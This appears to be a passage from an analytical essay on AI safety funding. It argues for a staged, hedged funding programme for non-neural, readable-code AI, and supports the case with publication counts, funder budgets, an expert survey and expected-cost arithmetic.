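AI companies have published little on alternatives to neural networks. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Only two concerned safety by design, compared with 31 on human feedback and 19 on interpretability. Even those two may not be about non-neural AI, since the category also includes brain emulation and mathematical theories of what an agent is.

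The companies have good commercial reasons for this. Human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass its maker. A new kind of AI might take years to develop and would probably be less capable at first. But the count by Delaney and colleagues leaves out unpublished research, and companies have reasons to keep valuable methods secret.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* covers the whole field and shows a similar pattern. It lists five publications on Guaranteed Safe AI, two on Scientist AI and six on making brain-like AI safe, but 44 on sparse coding, one method of interpreting networks, and 34 on testing what models can do. It estimates that companies employ the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff to improve models' behaviour by adjusting their outputs. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each topic, and a commenter from the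 company AE Studio reported that the review had listed the company's publications under titles that didn't exist, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

Funders don't seem to be filling the gap. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles 13 funders, whose expected 2026 spending totals about $1.85 billion, with some money counted twice. None of the profiles names non-neural AI as a priority. The largest of these funders, Coefficient Giving, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million, more than the hypothetical eight-year programme would cost, went to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research.

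Extra money can achieve more in a field that has little. Suppose each doubling of a field's budget produces the same amount of progress. An extra $10 million is about a seventieth of a doubling for a field that has $1 billion, but more than half a doubling for one that has $20 million. Even if a doubling were almost 40 times less useful in the smaller field, the $10 million would still do more good there. However, a field may be small because experts have looked at it and found little promise.

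AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, thinks experts reject unusual ideas too easily. In *Neglect*, it pictures a plan as a chain of 1,000 links, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of being weak. A critic who judges each link correctly 98 per cent of the time would flag about five weak links and 20 sound ones, so more than 80 per cent of the flagged links would be sound.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that rejecting the plan is a mistake. By the same figures, all 1,000 links are sound only 0.66 per cent of the time, so a critic who rejects the plan is right over 99 per cent of the time, even if the criticism picks out the wrong link. AE Studio replies that a 0.66 per cent chance of saving humanity is worth pursuing. That is reasonable if the money couldn't buy a bigger chance elsewhere, so the plan still has to be better than the other options. AE Studio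 also markets itself on its willingness to take on neglected problems, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

Experts currently favour more practical work. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 researchers to rate areas of AI safety from a list of 105. The researchers scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for how much $10 million could achieve in two years, and the team multiplied the two averages. Six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities. Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with 5 × 4.25 = 21.25 out of 25.

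This is weak evidence against non-neural AI. Only three or four people rated the top-ranked area, and the survey focused on language models. Theoretical work ranked low, but the lowest-ranked theory was about how neural networks learn, not about replacing them. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the two-year limit puts long-term research at a disadvantage, which would include any eight-year programme. Their definition of importance also assumes that people would implement a successful result, so it leaves out adoption, one of the largest obstacles for non-neural AI.

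Segerie and Gédéon call their plan to build AI from readable code "neglected, important, and tractable". Yet they say that the global priority should be safety culture as long as people keep blindly trying to build AI that can copy itself and act alone. They also think the world needs international coordination whether or not their plan goes ahead. These views are compatible, because the next million dollars may do more good in a neglected field even if most of the money should go elsewhere.

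Advocates of a halt put politics first. Dung and Mai also consider political action central, because it could make companies more willing to accept the costs of safer methods. Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist and a founder of Skype, combines several of these positions. According to Manifund, his priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits and off-switches for AI, safety specifications, and AI that enhances human intelligence.

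### Who should do the work

More money may not help if too few people can use it well. Coefficient Giving reports that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its grants. Its *Project Tailwind*, which invites people to found new safety organisations, calls top talent the bottleneck. A funder should therefore ask what a project's researchers would otherwise be doing.

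Suppose a specialist in formal verification could do four units of useful work on non-neural AI or one on neural safety, while an interpretability researcher could do two units on non-neural AI or five on neural safety. Even if each unit of neural safety work is worth twice as much, the verification specialist should work on non-neural AI, which would produce a value of four rather than two. The interpretability researcher should stay in neural safety, which would produce ten rather than two. A non-neural programme takes much less away from the rest of AI safety if it hires programming-language experts from universities than if it recruits from interpretability teams.

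A government can wait longer for results than a company that has to release a new model every few months. Dung and Mai suggest public funding for approaches that reduce performance, because publicly funded projects face less pressure to keep up with competitors. According to Manifund, AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA and the US National Science Foundation, already offers university-led teams about $1.5 million for a year of research on related subjects such as interpretability and assurance.

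A funder also has to consider where its money comes from. The Next Web reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The amount available for safety would then rise and fall with the value of AI companies.

This is a problem for a hedge because a serious accident or a long plateau in neural AI could make those shares collapse just when more people wanted an alternative. A donor who planned to pay for an eight-year programme with $100 million of AI shares would have only $40 million left if the shares fell by 60 per cent. To guard against this, the donor could sell enough shares at the start of each stage to pay for that whole stage.

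### A staged funding plan

Paying in stages limits how much a funder can lose on a method that doesn't work. The plan below divides the hypothetical $100 million, eight-year programme into three stages. Its thresholds are proposals. A funder should adjust them to the task and write them down before the first payment.

| Stage | Time and cost | Continue only if |
|---|---|---|
| Small comparison | 1 year, $2 million | The method stays readable when the task becomes ten times larger, and makes at most twice as many errors as a network |
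| Trial with real users | 2 years, $13 million | Reviewers find planted sabotage, and at least one organisation agrees to use a finished system |
| Full system | 5 years, $85 million | Yearly reviews show that the system is still on course to be in time, readable and wanted |

The four assumptions that Segerie and Gédéon set out to test can guide the first stage. They are scalability (the method can learn complicated patterns), compositionality (a large task divides into parts that people can review separately), understandability (people can make sense of those parts), and maintainability (the code stays in good order as it grows).

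For example, several teams could each build a system that recognises ten kinds of flower, then one that recognises a hundred. At both sizes, reading the code should improve people's predictions of a system's answers more than studying the inside of an equally accurate network does. Newcomers should also be able to change how the system recognises one flower without making it worse at recognising the others. Segerie and Gédéon's flower recogniser would not yet pass, because it made three times as many errors as an ordinary network.

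The second stage should use a task that somebody needs done, such as checking the software in a water system. This would test whether people want the result, which matters as much as whether it works. An independent team would hide back doors in some of the proposed code to see how many the reviewers caught. The team would also check how much the system relied on any neural networks inside it.

The third stage is by far the most expensive, so it should start only if there is a credible prospect that someone will use the system. An AI company could commit to adopting it, a regulator could require something like it, or power grid operators might want it for defence. A long halt that permitted the research would also justify this stage.

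Staging costs much less than paying for everything at once. Suppose a fifth of projects pass the first stage, half of those pass the second, and half of the survivors produce a working system. The chance of success is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, as before. But the expected cost is

2 + (0.2 × 13) + (0.1 × 85) = $13.1 million

instead of $100 million. Tests also make mistakes. If each of the two tests wrongly rejected a fifth of the projects that would have succeeded, the chance of success would fall to 3.2 per cent, but the funder would still get nearly five times as much chance of success per dollar.

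This changes the earlier comparison, which used the replacement's full cost of $100 million. At $13.1 million, the replacement would offer the most value per dollar even with a three-year median, unless the funder could also pay for the other options in stages. Neural safety research could have early tests, though a campaign for a halt might show few clear results until late. Staging therefore helps the hedge most where failures show up early, before much money is spent.

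Reviews also take time. If they add six months in total, the chance of finishing in time with a three-year median falls from 16 to 14 per cent. To limit the delay, reviewers could start before a stage ends, and a team that has passed most of its tests could begin recruiting for the next stage.

A project should also stop if it becomes dangerous, however well it does on the other tests. Segerie and Gédéon recognise that a plainly coded system might be extraordinarily fast or need very little data, but they aren't very worried yet because the project is still so unlikely to succeed. The funder and the team should agree on a limit while success is still unlikely, because a team that has suddenly succeeded will find it much harder to stop. The contract should also guarantee the team's salaries during a pause, so that nobody loses their job because they reported a dangerous result.

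Funders should also move money in response to outside events. If a funder's median estimate of the time until dangerous neural AI fell to two years, an eight-year programme would have only a 6 per cent chance of finishing in time, and most of its budget would do more good if spent on defensive tools or neural safety. If governments agreed on a ten-year halt that allowed supervised non-neural research, the funder could support several possible replacements for neural networks at once, since they would no longer all be likely to arrive too late. If neural networks stopped improving for several years, the funder could also extend projects that had passed their readability tests but fallen behind on performance.

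Teams that fail should publish what they tried, which test they failed and why, leaving out anything that could help someone build a dangerous system. A clear account of a failed $2 million project could save the next funder from paying for the same mistake.
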